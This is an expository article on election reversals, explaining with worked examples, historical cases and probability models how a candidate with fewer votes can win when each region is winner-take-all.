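# How a candidate with fewer votes can win when each region is winner-take-all, and how often it happens

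## Two-stage voting and what counts as a reversal

Many elections take place in two stages. Voters are divided into regions, which may be states, constituencies or the member countries of a union. The candidate with more votes in a region takes its whole weight, which may be a single parliamentary seat or a block of electoral votes. The candidate with the greater total weight wins. US presidential elections follow this pattern in nearly every state, and British general elections follow it in every constituency. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) lists the Council of Ministers of the European Union and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, as examples alongside the US Electoral College.

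Under such a rule, the candidate with fewer votes can win, as George W. Bush did in the 2000 US presidential election with 47.9% of the vote to Al Gore's 48.4%. Scholars have studied the theory of such results since the 1940s, but they have not all counted the same elections as reversals.

### The definition

In *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) write each vote as +1 or −1. If +1 is a vote for candidate A and −1 a vote for candidate B, the sum of a region's votes is positive if A leads there and negative if B leads. In the second stage, the region counts only as +1 or −1, multiplied by its voting weight, which is the number of seats or electoral votes it casts as a block. A wins if the weighted sum across regions is positive. A region that A carries by one vote therefore contributes as much as a region of the same weight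 that A carries by a million.

A reversal is a result in which the sum of votes and the sum of weights have opposite signs. One candidate wins the popular vote, the total over all regions, while the other wins more regions or, where the weights differ, more weight. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, express this condition as inequalities for N regions of n voters each. If nᵢ is the number of votes for A in region i, then A wins by a reversal when nᵢ > n/2 in more than half of the regions while n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N < Nn/2. Swapping the candidates gives the condition for B. The definition does not depend on the size of the popular margin, which is the popular-vote winner's lead in percentage points of the two-candidate vote.

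It helps to assume that n and N are both odd. No region can then tie, the count of regions cannot tie, and since an odd number times an odd number is odd, the popular vote cannot tie either. (With unequal weights, the total weight has to be odd as well.)

### Names, and the contrast with Condorcet

The political scientist Nicholas Miller calls a win by the candidate with fewer votes an "election inversion". Public commentators tend to prefer "wrong winner", "divided verdict" or "misfire". Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, use "compound majority paradox" and "referendum paradox". In *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, Miller (2011) credits the first theoretical work on inversions to Kenneth May, who in 1948 tried to calculate how often they should occur under a particular probability model.

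The last of these comes from Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*. Nurmi imagined an electorate of 100 and a parliament of nine members, each representing the 11 or 12 people who had voted for them. Six members each have five supporters in favour of a proposal and six against. The supporters of the other three members are all in favour. A referendum passes the proposal by 64 votes to 36, but a parliament whose members follow their own supporters rejects it by six to three. The "regions" here are groups of supporters who need not live near each other, but the arithmetic is the same as in an election. Nurmi presented the paradox as new to the literature, although May had written about it half a century earlier.

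Nurmi also separated it from the better-known voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. One majority then prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Such a cycle requires at least three options, while a reversal requires one question with two answers. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that a unique majority must exist when there are only two answers. In a reversal, the side that clearly has the majority loses, whereas Condorcet's cycle leaves it unclear what the majority wants.

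### Hard cases

Real elections can have an even number of votes or more than two candidates. The Electoral College has 538 votes, so a 269–269 tie is possible. A tied count is not a reversal on the definition above, because the winner of the popular vote has not lost the count. Whoever breaks the tie may still choose the other candidate, but that is a separate decision with its own rules. Ties are fairly common when the regions are few and equal. If each of N regions is equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of the regions divided by 2 to the power N. That is 37.5% for four regions and about 11% for fifty. Feix and colleagues accordingly find lower probabilities of a reversal for even numbers of regions than for odd ones.

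Third parties make it harder to decide what counts as a reversal. In the British election of 1951, Labour won 48.7% of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0% and 321 seats. Most writers count this as a reversal, although Labour had only a plurality (more votes than anyone else, but less than half), and we cannot tell from the ballots which of the two parties a majority would have chosen if no others had stood. The usual remedy is to calculate each party's share of the two-party vote, leaving out all other votes. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, give the example of Florida in 2000, where Bush won 48.847% of all votes but 50.005% of the votes for the two main candidates.

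This rescaling is harmless as long as every region's winner was one of the two main candidates. But in Arkansas in 1968, George Wallace won with 38.7%, ahead of Richard Nixon on 31.0% and Hubert Humphrey on 30.3%. The two-party calculation, which Geruso and colleagues apply in a robustness check, gives Nixon 50.6%, although he lost the state. Miller's historical analysis mostly leaves such elections out.

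Rescaling also cannot deal with a divided opposition. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln led three opponents in both popular and electoral votes, so the recorded result contains no reversal. Miller merges the three opponents, who together had outpolled Lincoln, into one, and finds that Lincoln would still have won. Lincoln had an absolute majority in every state he carried except California and Oregon, so even with all of New Jersey's electors added to the opposition's total, only 11 electoral votes shift to the opposition. Miller calls this a "latent" inversion. It rests on the strong assumption that every opposition voter would have backed the same man, and it should be counted separately from results that actually occurred.

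Scholars openly disagree about whether the US election of 1824 counts as a reversal. Feix and colleagues include it in their list of American reversals, but Miller (2021), in *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, calls that a misclassification. According to the National Archives' *1824 Electoral College Results*, Andrew Jackson received 99 electoral votes, John Quincy Adams 84, William Crawford 41 and Henry Clay 37. None had the 131 needed for a majority, so the House of Representatives chose the president. Each state's delegation had one vote, and Adams won with 13 of the 24. Jackson had also received more popular votes than Adams, 153,544 to 108,740, according to *Presidential election decided in the House*.

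Miller's argument is stronger. Jackson finished ahead of Adams in both popular and electoral votes, and the House of Representatives then chose Adams. The election also fails the definition of a reversal on other grounds. Only 18 of the 24 states held a popular vote for electors, so the national total is incomplete, and the Archives' table shows that five states, including New York, split their electoral votes between candidates. Those who count 1824 as a reversal are using a looser definition, which requires only that the candidate with the most recorded votes did not take office.

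Whether the 1960 election was a reversal depends on how Alabama's popular votes are counted. Peculiarities of the state's ballot make it unclear how many votes John F. Kennedy received there, and one way of counting puts Nixon ahead nationally. Miller finds that count somewhat implausible, while Geruso and colleagues think there are reasonable arguments for it.

A reversal, as the term is used here, changes who wins, so it doesn't include cases where two losers rank differently in votes and seats. In the British election of 2024, Reform UK won 4,117,610 votes and 5 seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 3,519,143 votes and 72 seats, according to the UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. But Labour came first in both votes and seats, and neither of the smaller parties was in a position to govern. Miller describes a similar pattern in 1860 as "manifest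 but inconsequential", when Stephen Douglas had more popular votes but fewer electoral votes than either John Breckinridge or John Bell.

### Enlarged leads and drawn boundaries

Winner-take-all regions exaggerate the leader's advantage far more often than they reverse the result. A candidate with 52% in every region takes all of them. In 1988 Michael Dukakis received 46.1% of the two-party vote but carried states worth only 112 of the 538 electoral votes, about 21%. The exaggeration was greater in Labour's 2024 victory. ElectionGuide (2024) gives the party 33.7% of the vote and 411 of the 650 seats, and *The most disproportionate UK election* notes that Labour doubled its seats while its vote share rose by only 1.6 points. Neither election was a reversal, because the candidate or party with the most votes won.

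Italy, San Marino and Armenia have deliberately enlarged the winner's lead in seats by adopting "majority jackpot" systems, so that some party always holds a majority. Scriven and Kohli (2026) analyse these systems in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*.

The distinction matters when comparing studies, since not all of them measure reversals. Kirsch and Toth look for the voting weights that minimise the average squared gap between the popular vote's margin and the weighted sum of regional decisions. By that measure, a council that votes unanimously for a proposal with 51% public support performs badly, even though a referendum would have produced the same decision. Kirsch and Toth chose this stricter measure because the other 49% might feel the council does not represent them at all.

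Gerrymandering, the drawing of boundaries to favour one side, can cause a reversal, and Nurmi describes it as one way to use the paradox strategically. Miller estimates that Hillary Clinton needed about 51.5% of the two-party vote to win in 2016 under the actual state-by-state system, and would have needed about 53% if most electoral votes had gone by congressional district. Miller tentatively attributes the difference to Republican gerrymandering after 2010. Reversals can also happen without gerrymandering, as they did in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016, when nobody had redrawn state borders to suit a candidate. Miller shows that they can occur without unequal weights too, although critics often blame the extra electoral votes that small states receive.

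### Some statistics

Calculating the probability of a reversal requires an assumption about how votes vary. The simplest is that each of the n voters in a region tosses a fair coin. The votes are then independent, meaning that knowing how some people voted doesn't help predict how anyone else did. On average, A receives n/2 votes. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread equal to the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is √n/2. For 10,000 voters that is 50 votes, or half a percentage point. For a million it is 500 votes, or a twentieth of a point. As the electorate grows, the spread increases in votes but shrinks as a percentage, because most of the individual deviations cancel.

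As the number of voters grows, the distribution of A's total also approaches the bell curve, or normal distribution, a result known as the central limit theorem. Totals near the middle can occur in more ways than extreme ones. For example, four voters can vote in 16 equally likely ways, of which one gives A all four votes, four give A three votes, and six give an even split. In a normal distribution, about 68% of results lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two, so in a region of a million coin-tossers, A would get between 49.9% and 50.1% of the vote in roughly 19 elections out of 20.

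Real regions look nothing like that. Feix and colleagues count four states where the Democratic share was under 30% in 2000 and three where it was over 60%. People in the same place have things in common, and their votes are correlated, meaning they tend to go the same way. Kirsch and Toth represent this by giving each region a shared bias t, a number between −1 and 1 that varies at random from one election to the next. Given t, each voter independently chooses A with probability (1 + t)/2. But someone who does not know t and sees the first hundred voters lean towards A should expect the next hundred to do the same.

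Correlation between voters can make the lead much larger. If a million voters each toss a fair coin, the standard deviation of the lead is 1,000 votes. If they share a bias of just 0.04, which makes each voter 52% likely to choose A, the expected lead is 40,000. The lead now grows in proportion to n instead of √n, because the shared bias pushes votes in the same direction. The possible leads may also no longer form a bell curve, since in a large region their distribution takes the same shape as the distribution of the bias.

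It also matters whether voters share a bias within their region or across the whole country. If each region draws its own bias, votes are correlated within regions but independent between them. A national bias correlates votes across regions too. Geruso and colleagues include both in their model of US elections, where a state's result is its usual level plus a national shock and a state shock.

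## How fewer votes can win more regions

Nine voters are enough for the candidate with fewer votes to win. Miller divides them into three regions of three, which vote (R,R,D), (R,R,D) and (D,D,D). Candidate D has five votes and candidate R has four, but R wins by carrying two of the three regions. The regions have equal numbers of voters and equal weight, so the result depends only on how each candidate's votes are distributed among them.

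### Votes that gain nothing

A candidate needs two votes to carry a region of three voters. R gets two votes in each of the two regions it carries and none in the other, so all four of its votes help to carry a region. Only two of D's five votes do, because two are in regions that R carries and one is more than D needs in the region it carries.

The same count works for a region with any odd number of voters n. The winner needs (n + 1)/2 votes, so the other (n − 1)/2 gain nothing, whether the region is close or unanimous. These are the loser's votes and the winner's surplus votes. In large regions they make up just under half of all votes, and only their split between the candidates varies. In the nine-voter example there are three such votes, all for D.

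Miller uses this division to compare how well the two American parties' votes are placed. To remove other influences, Miller first makes each state's weight proportional to its number of voters, then shifts every state's result by the same amount until the pivotal state is tied. If neither party's votes are better placed, each party's wasted votes should be about 25% of the national vote. In 1988 the figures were 25.24% for the Republicans and 24.76% for the Democrats, so neither party had much of an advantage.

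### The mean and the median

A reversal can be described more compactly using one candidate's share of the two-candidate vote in each region. If all regions have the same number of voters, the candidate's share of the popular vote is the mean of these regional shares, and the candidate wins the popular vote if that mean is above one half.

Whether a candidate wins most regions depends on their median share, which is the middle share when the regions are listed from weakest to strongest. With an odd number of regions, a candidate whose median is above one half wins a majority of them, because they carry the middle region and every stronger one, while a candidate whose median is below one half loses a majority. A reversal occurs when one half lies between the candidate's mean and median shares. In the nine-voter example, D's regional shares are 33.3%, 33.3% and 100%, so the mean is 55.6% and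 the median is 33.3%.

A candidate's mean and median vote shares across regions differ when the variation between regions is lopsided, for example when the candidate has overwhelming support in a few regions and narrowly loses many others. The strongholds raise the mean without changing the median. Large differences between regions are not enough to create this gap. For example, shares of 32%, 42%, 52%, 62% and 72% have a mean and a median of 52%.

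Suppose candidate A wins 44%, 46%, 48%, 56% and 66% of the vote in five equal regions. A's mean share is 52%, which wins the popular vote, but the median is 48%, so A loses the election by three regions to two. A uniform swing changes A's support by the same number of percentage points in every region. A swing of two points to A would raise the median to 50% and the mean to 54%. So with this pattern of regional differences, A wins the popular vote but loses the election with any share between 50% and 54%.

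That range, the reversal interval, is as wide as the gap between the mean and the median, because a uniform swing moves both by the same amount. If A's mean is g points above A's median, A needs more than 50 + g percent of the popular vote to carry most regions. If the mean is g points below the median, A needs only more than 50 − g percent. A given pattern can therefore produce reversals in favour of only one candidate.

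Uniform swing is a simplification, and it breaks down when the regions are very lopsided. In the nine-voter example the gap is 22.2 points, but D cannot gain any more votes in a region that is already unanimous. Miller accepts that a large swing can push a state's hypothetical share below 0% or above 100%, but regards this as unimportant when the question is what happens near an even national vote. The intervals Miller measures in real presidential elections are rarely more than two points wide. (With regions of unequal size or weight, the mean and median both need weighting too.)

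We can also state the condition in terms of margins. Suppose that A wins w regions by an average of a votes and loses l regions by an average of b votes, where w is greater than l. A's national lead is then wa − lb, and a reversal occurs when this lead is negative, which means that b/a is greater than w/l. In the nine-voter example, R wins two regions by one vote each and loses one by three votes, so b/a is 3 and w/l is 2.

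A party can win a 650-seat parliament by 326 seats to 324 with fewer votes than its opponent if its average margin of defeat is 0.7% larger than its average margin of victory. If it wins twice as many seats as its opponent, its average margin of defeat must be more than twice its average margin of victory. A reversal is therefore harder to produce when one party wins many more regions than the other.

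### The smallest winning vote

A candidate wins with the fewest votes by carrying a bare majority of the regions, each by one vote, and receiving no votes anywhere else. With k regions of n voters each, where k and n are odd, the candidate needs (n + 1)/2 votes in each of (k + 1)/2 regions, or (k + 1)(n + 1)/4 votes in total. For three regions of three voters, the total is four, so R won with the fewest votes possible.

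Dividing by the kn voters gives the smallest winning share:

¼ × (1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/n)

As the regions become more numerous and more populous, the smallest winning share of the vote falls towards 25%. Both have to grow, because with only three regions the share never falls below a third, however many people vote. At the limit, the winner has just over 50% in just over half of the regions and no votes in the rest, so the winner's median share across regions is about 50% and the mean is about 25%. The other candidate loses with almost 75% of the vote. Miller finds this "25%–75% rule" mentioned in passing in a 1942 book by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, and more formally in May's 1948 article.

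Swapping the number of regions with the number of voters in each doesn't change the minimum number of votes needed to win. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) gives an example in which 15 voters form three groups of five, and six votes can win if three fall in each of two groups. In an example from *Complexities of Majority Voting*, 15 voters form five districts of three, and a party with six votes, two in each of three districts, defeats a party with nine (60%).

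If the total number of voters is fixed, the smallest winning vote depends on how we divide them. Multiplying out the formula gives (kn + k + n + 1)/4. Since kn is fixed, this is smallest when k + n is smallest, which happens when k and n are equal. The table shows this for 81 voters and also includes two divisions with extra stages of voting.

| Division of 81 voters | Smallest winning vote | Share |
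|---|---|---|
| One direct vote | 41 | 50.6% |
| 3 regions of 27 | 28 | 34.6% |
| 9 regions of 9 | 25 | 30.9% |
| 27 regions of 3 | 28 | 34.6% |
| 3 regions, each of 3 districts of 9 | 20 | 24.7% |
| Four stages, in threes throughout | 16 | 19.8% |

Böttcher and Kernell reach a similar result for the probability that a two-stage vote picks the correct one of two options. They assume that each voter independently chooses correctly with the same probability, which is greater than one half. For large electorates, they prove that the vote is least likely to pick the correct option when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each. Their calculations indicate that this holds for small electorates too. However, swapping the two numbers can change the probability of a correct result. Under the same assumptions, 27 groups of three choose correctly more often than three groups of 27, although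 28 votes can win in either case.

Each extra stage allows a smaller minority to win. If districts choose the winner of a region and regions choose the winner of the country, a candidate needs only a bare majority of votes in a bare majority of districts in a bare majority of regions. The limit is then one half cubed, or 12.5%, and a fourth stage would halve it again. Böttcher and Kernell show that a three-stage vote of 729 people differs most from a direct vote when there are nine regions, each with nine districts of nine people. A candidate can then win with 125 votes, or 17%. With two stages, a candidate needs at least 196 votes, in 27 regions of 27 people.

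### Two large reversals, one invented and one nearly real

*Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lahrach and Merlin, 2010) gives in full a larger example by Nurmi, which shows how far a reversal can go even when all districts have the same number of voters. A country of 62 million voters has 200 districts of 310,000 each. In 150 of them, 110,000 people favour a proposal and 200,000 oppose it. In the other 50, everyone favours it. A referendum would pass the proposal by 32 million votes to 30 million, or 51.6% to 48.4%. But if all representatives vote with the majority in their district, parliament rejects it by 150 votes to 50.

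In the median district, 35.5% of voters favour the proposal, about 16 points below the national figure. Supporters have 16.5 million votes in districts they lose and another 7.7 million beyond what they need in districts they win, so about three quarters of their votes don't help them win a district. If support rose to just under half in the 150 districts that oppose the proposal, 62.5% of the country would favour it and parliament would still reject it by 150 to 50. The opponents have far more votes than they need, because about 15.7 million would be enough to defeat the proposal, with 155,001 in each of 101 districts.

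The American election of 1860 came close to this pattern. In Miller's counterfactual version, the combined opposition to Abraham Lincoln has 60.16% of the popular vote to Lincoln's 39.82% but loses the electoral vote 134 to 169.

Lincoln carries most of the free states, generally by modest margins, while the opposition takes nearly all the votes in the slave states, where the extra votes gain it nothing. After the adjustments that Miller also applies to 1988, about twice as many opposition votes as Republican votes are wasted. Unequal weights cannot explain the result, since on balance they favoured the South.

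Lincoln's 39.82% is still well above the theoretical minimum, which requires only about half of the vote in states that cast about half of the total. The states he carries in this version cast about 67% of the popular vote, so his average share in them was at most about 59%. He also had 17 electoral votes to spare. Even so, the case shows that deep regional division can bring a country much closer to the minimum than an ordinary close election does.

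### Chambers's theorem

In the nine-voter example, if one of the three D voters in the last region changes to R, D still carries that region and R still carries the other two. But R now has five votes and D four, so R wins the popular vote instead of D. Because the regional winners are the same in both cases, any method that uses only the regional winners will give the same result in both, and in one of them that result will not match the popular vote.

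A different voting rule might at least give the same result with regions as without them. Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, investigates which rules do so, under three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone votes for the same option, it wins.
- Anonymity: the result depends on how many people vote for each option, whoever they are.
- Representative consistency: for any group of voters and any division into districts, a two-stage vote gives the same result as a direct one. Both stages use the same rule, and in the second stage each district's choice counts once for every voter in the district.

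The theorem assumes a finite list of options and a rule that works for any number of voters. Chambers proves that only rules that let each voter veto certain options satisfy the three conditions. With two candidates, there are two such rules. One elects A if at least one person votes for A, and the other does the same for B. District boundaries don't affect the result under either rule, but under the first, one vote for A can defeat a million for B. Since neither rule treats the candidates alike, Miller reads the theorem as showing that no neutral two-stage rule can exclude reversals.

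*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2005) makes the reasoning behind this easier to follow. Suppose two districts of equal size have different vote shares but the same winner. Under representative consistency, replacing one with the other inside any larger electorate doesn't change the national result. Such pairs must exist because there are only two possible winners and many possible vote shares. By repeating and combining these replacements, Chambers shows that the same candidate must win in every electorate where both candidates receive votes, so if A wins with 99% of the vote, A must also win with 1%.

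One could object that these conditions are too strict for a rule that must always name a winner, since no such rule can treat both the voters and the candidates equally when two voters disagree. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) therefore allows ties. With two options, only one neutral rule then satisfies the conditions, and it declares a tie unless everyone agrees. If voters rank four or more options, no neutral rule satisfies them.

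Another objection is to the demand that the result be the same for every possible division of the voters. In *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*, Bervoets and Merlin (2011) fix the numbers of voters and regions and allow each region its own rule, but they let boundaries move freely, so regions can be any size. In their example, three voters for A and two for B are divided into three regions. If A's supporters all share one region, B wins the other two. If one of A's supporters has a region alone and the other two share a region with a B voter, A wins two regions to one.

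Bervoets and Merlin find that, with two candidates and unanimity required within each region, the result is independent of boundaries only if the same candidate always wins or the outcome changes only when everyone votes the same way. One of the permitted rules elects A only if every voter chooses B. If they require unanimity only in regions with a single voter, they also obtain "parity rules", under which the winner depends on whether a candidate gets an odd or even number of votes. They conclude that constitutions designed to escape such manipulation "are left with very few ugly options".

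Their proofs rely on regions with a single voter, and they leave open what happens when all regions must have the same larger size. A parity rule can do better in that case than in general. If the number of regions and the number of voters in each are both odd, we can give every region, and then the country, to the candidate with an odd number of votes. This rule respects unanimity, treats the candidates alike and gives the same result with or without regions, but it can still elect the candidate with fewer votes. For example, a candidate with three votes out of nine would win, but would lose after gaining a fourth.

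Chambers avoids the problem by letting regions pass on more than the winner's name. Under proportional representation, each region passes on its vote shares, and averaging these, weighted by the number of voters, gives the national shares wherever the boundaries run. Chambers also describes rules that come arbitrarily close to winner-take-all. A region where a candidate has 52% of the vote might give that candidate 99.9% of its weight, as long as every different vote share produces a different division of the weight. The second stage can then recover the exact votes. If the office goes to whoever has more than half of them, the outcome is the same as in a direct election.

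## The chance of a reversal with three equal regions

The chance of a reversal depends on how likely each pattern of votes is. Most theoretical work starts from one of two simple assumptions about this, and with three regions of equal size and weight we can work out the chance by hand under either one. For large regions, it is 16.2% under one assumption and 12.5% under the other.

### Two models of how people vote

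In the independent-voter model, all voters toss a fair coin to choose between candidates A and B. Social choice theorists call this Impartial Culture, or IC, and Feix and colleagues trace it to Guilbaud's work on Condorcet's paradox. Two voters agree half of the time, whether or not they live in the same region, so the correlation between their votes is zero. (When both candidates are equally popular on average, the correlation is twice the chance of agreement minus one. It is 0 for unrelated votes and 1 for votes that always match.)

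The independent-region model draws a separate support level p for each region, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each voter in the region chooses A with probability p. Two voters in the same region both choose A with probability p², which averages 1/3 over all values of p. Both choose B with the same average probability, so they agree two thirds of the time and the correlation between their votes is 1/3. Voters in different regions agree half of the time, because their regions' support levels are independent.

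An urn can generate the same votes. It starts with one ball for A and one for B. Each voter in the region draws a ball, votes for that candidate, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. After the first vote, two of the three balls match the first voter's choice, so the second voter again has a two-thirds chance of agreeing. If no balls were added, each vote would be an independent coin toss. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, describe this urn for voters who rank three candidates.

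The independent-region model makes counting easy because A is equally likely to receive any number of votes from 0 to n in a region of n voters. To see why, suppose we pick n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the region's level of support for A, and each of the others belongs to a voter, who chooses A if their number is below the first. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so A's vote count is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n.

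May used this model in 1948 without naming it. *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) lists several later authors who rediscovered it, including Good and Mayer in 1975, Chamberlain and Rothschild in 1981, and Feix and colleagues. Feix and colleagues still stated in the abstract of their 2004 paper that no study had evaluated the likelihood of reversals theoretically.

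De Mouzon and colleagues call the independent-region model IAC* and use IAC, for Impartial Anonymous Culture, for a model in which the whole country shares one support level. But Feix and colleagues use IAC for the independent-region model, so two papers can report very different probabilities "under IAC" and both be correct.

### Counting nine voters

Three voters can vote in eight ways, so three regions of three voters have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible voting patterns. A candidate needs at least four votes to win two regions, and can have at most four of the nine votes while losing the popular vote. The winner of a reversal therefore always has two votes in each of two regions and none in the third, as in the earlier example.

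A region can split two to one for a given candidate in three ways, since any of the three voters can be in the minority, but it can be unanimous for a given candidate in only one way. That makes 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 patterns for a given winner and a given unanimous region. With two possible winners and three possible unanimous regions, the total is 54. Under the independent-voter model all 512 patterns are equally likely, so the chance of a reversal is 54/512, or 10.5%.

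Under the independent-region model, A is equally likely to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes in each region. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of regional totals. Six of them are reversals, so the chance of a reversal is 6/64, or 9.4%.

Correlation within regions doubles the chance that a region gives a candidate no votes, from 1/8 to 1/4, which makes reversals more likely. But it also lowers the chance of winning a region with exactly two votes, from 3/8 to 1/4, and a reversal needs two such wins. Together, these changes multiply the chance of a reversal by 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9, so reversals become slightly rarer.

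### Large regions of independent voters

For large regions it is easier to measure areas than to count patterns. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts by which A's votes in the three regions exceed half, measured in standard deviations. With nᵢ votes for A among n voters, xᵢ is (nᵢ − n/2) divided by √n/2. One way for A to win by a reversal is to carry regions 1 and 2 and lose the popular vote:

x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ < 0

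There are six such cases, since any of the three regions can be the one the winner loses, and either candidate can be the winner. No other reversals are possible, because a candidate who carries all three regions also wins the popular vote.

We can plot each election as a point (x₁, x₂, x₃) in three-dimensional space. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same positive number doesn't change whether the point meets the conditions, so the points that meet them form a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin.

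For large n, each coordinate follows a normal distribution. The three are independent, so their joint density is proportional to e to the power −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2. The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so all directions are equally likely. The chance that an election falls in the cone is therefore the share of all directions that the cone covers. This share is the cone's solid angle, which is the area it cuts from a sphere of radius 1, divided by the sphere's total surface area of 4π.

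The cone cuts out a triangle with curved sides. On such a sphere, the area of a triangle equals the sum of its angles in radians minus π, and its angles are the angles between the sides of the cone. The planes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 meet at 90°. Each of them meets the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 at an angle with cosine √3/3, which is about 54.74°. The three angles add up to 199.47°, or 19.47° more than 180°. On the same scale the whole sphere measures 720°, so the cone covers 2.7% of all directions. Six cones cover 16.2%. In radians, the calculation is:

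6 × (2·arccos(√3/3) − π/2) / 4π = 3·arccos(√3/3)/π − 3/4 ≈ 0.16226

Feix and colleagues find the same angles from the sides of the triangle, which measure 45°, 45° and 60°. (Their 2002 version has 90° for the last side, a slip that does not affect the result.)

We can also derive the formula without a sphere. Each region supplies a third of the variance of the national lead, so the correlation between a region's lead and the national lead is √(1/3), or √3/3. Two normal quantities with correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π. Each region therefore votes against the popular-vote winner 30.4% of the time, and the average number of regions that do so is three times that, or 0.912.

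In a quarter of elections, all three regions vote the same way, so none opposes the popular-vote winner. In the other three quarters, one or two do. If it were always one, the average number of opposing regions would be 0.75. The actual average is 0.162 higher because some elections are reversals, in which two regions oppose the popular-vote winner. Each reversal adds one extra opposing region, so the chance of a reversal is 0.162.

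### Large regions with their own support levels

Under the independent-region model, the chance of a reversal has an exact formula for any odd n. To carry regions 1 and 2, A needs at least (n + 1)/2 votes in each, or n + 1 in total. To lose the popular vote, A can have at most (3n − 1)/2 votes. A can therefore have up to m = (n − 3)/2 votes beyond the n + 1, and these can fall in any of the three regions without changing who carries each one.

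There are (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6 ways to distribute up to m votes among three regions. Substituting for m gives (n − 1)(n + 1)(n + 3)/48. We then multiply by six for the six cases and divide by (n + 1)³, the number of equally likely combinations of regional totals. The chance of a reversal is:

(n² + 2n − 3) / (8(n + 1)²)

Feix and colleagues obtain this same formula. It also equals 1/8 × (1 − 4/(n + 1)²), which shows more clearly that the chance rises quickly towards 1/8 as n grows. The table compares it with the chance under the independent-voter model, which we can calculate by counting weighted patterns as we did for nine voters.

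| Voters per region | Independent voters | Independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 13.8% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 14.3% | 12.0% |
| Very many | 16.2% | 12.5% |

The independent-region model is within 0.1 percentage points of its limit once each region has 21 voters. The independent-voter model approaches its limit more slowly, falling short by about 17/n percentage points in all four finite cases in the table.

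The limit of 1/8 is also a volume. In a large region, A's share of the vote is almost exactly the support level drawn for that region. If we plot the three regional shares as coordinates, the possible elections are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, so the chance of a reversal is the volume of the part where reversals occur.

Suppose that A carries two regions with shares of 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, and loses the third with 1/2 − c. This is a reversal when c is greater than a + b. For a given c, the possible values of a and b form a triangle of area c²/2. Adding up these triangles as c goes from 0 to 1/2 gives a pyramid with its tip at the centre of the cube and its base on one face. Its volume is (1/2)³/6 = 1/48, so the six pyramids have a total volume of 6/48 = 1/8.

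Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, checked this result with general software for computing the volumes of many-sided solids. They also found a probability of 0.125 for three regions, but disagreed with Feix and colleagues about the figure for five.

### Why size and width cancel out

The two models produce reversals at nearly the same rate, even though the margins within each region are very different. In a region of a million voters, the leading candidate is typically ahead by roughly 1,000 votes if each voter tosses a coin, but by an average of 500,000 if the region draws its own support level.

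A reversal depends only on how the regional leads compare with each other. Under both models, the regions split two to one in three quarters of elections, and the split is a reversal if the lead in the lone region is larger than the other two leads combined. Doubling all three leads doesn't change the result. When the regions are large, a bigger electorate increases the typical lead by the same factor in every region under either model, so the chance of a reversal stays the same.

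In the independent-region model, the chance of a reversal is still 12.5% when support for A varies over a narrower, more realistic range than 0% to 100%. Feix and colleagues let support range evenly from 1/2 − D to 1/2 + D, so A's share in a region is 1/2 − D + 2Dε, where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. A carries the region when ε is above 1/2, and wins the popular vote when the average ε across regions is above 1/2. Neither condition depends on D, so the chance is the same whether support ranges from 0% to 100% or only from 49% to 51%.

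Narrowing the range reduces the correlation between voters in a region, which is 4D²/3, from 1/3 for the full range to about 0.0001 for the range from 49% to 51%. The chance of a reversal therefore cannot depend simply on this correlation.

The cancellation works only if every region has the same range. If support in one region varies over a range twice as wide as in each of the other two, that region more often outweighs the other two combined, and the chance of a reversal rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. *Probability of Majority Inversion with Three States and Interval Preferences* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2023) extends May's model to regions with different ranges and populations.

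The range must also be wide compared with the random variation from individual voters, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points in a region of a million voters. If D shrinks to zero, only this variation remains, so the model becomes the independent-voter model and the chance of a reversal is 16.2%.

The chance of a reversal is 12.5% when support is spread evenly and 16.2% when it follows a bell curve. With an even spread, large leads are as common as small ones, and no lead can exceed a fixed maximum. A bell curve produces many small leads and a few much larger ones, so the lead in the lone region exceeds the combined lead in the other two more often, in 21.6% of two-to-one splits instead of 16.7%.

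Other distributions of the leads can move the chance further. If every region votes 55% to 45% one way or the other, the leads are all equal and a reversal is impossible. At the other extreme, leads may vary so much that the largest nearly always exceeds the other two combined. Two-to-one splits occur 3/4 of the time, and the lone region has the largest lead in a third of them, so the chance of a reversal approaches 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%. The chance cannot exceed 25% if the three regions are independent, follow the same distribution and favour neither candidate.

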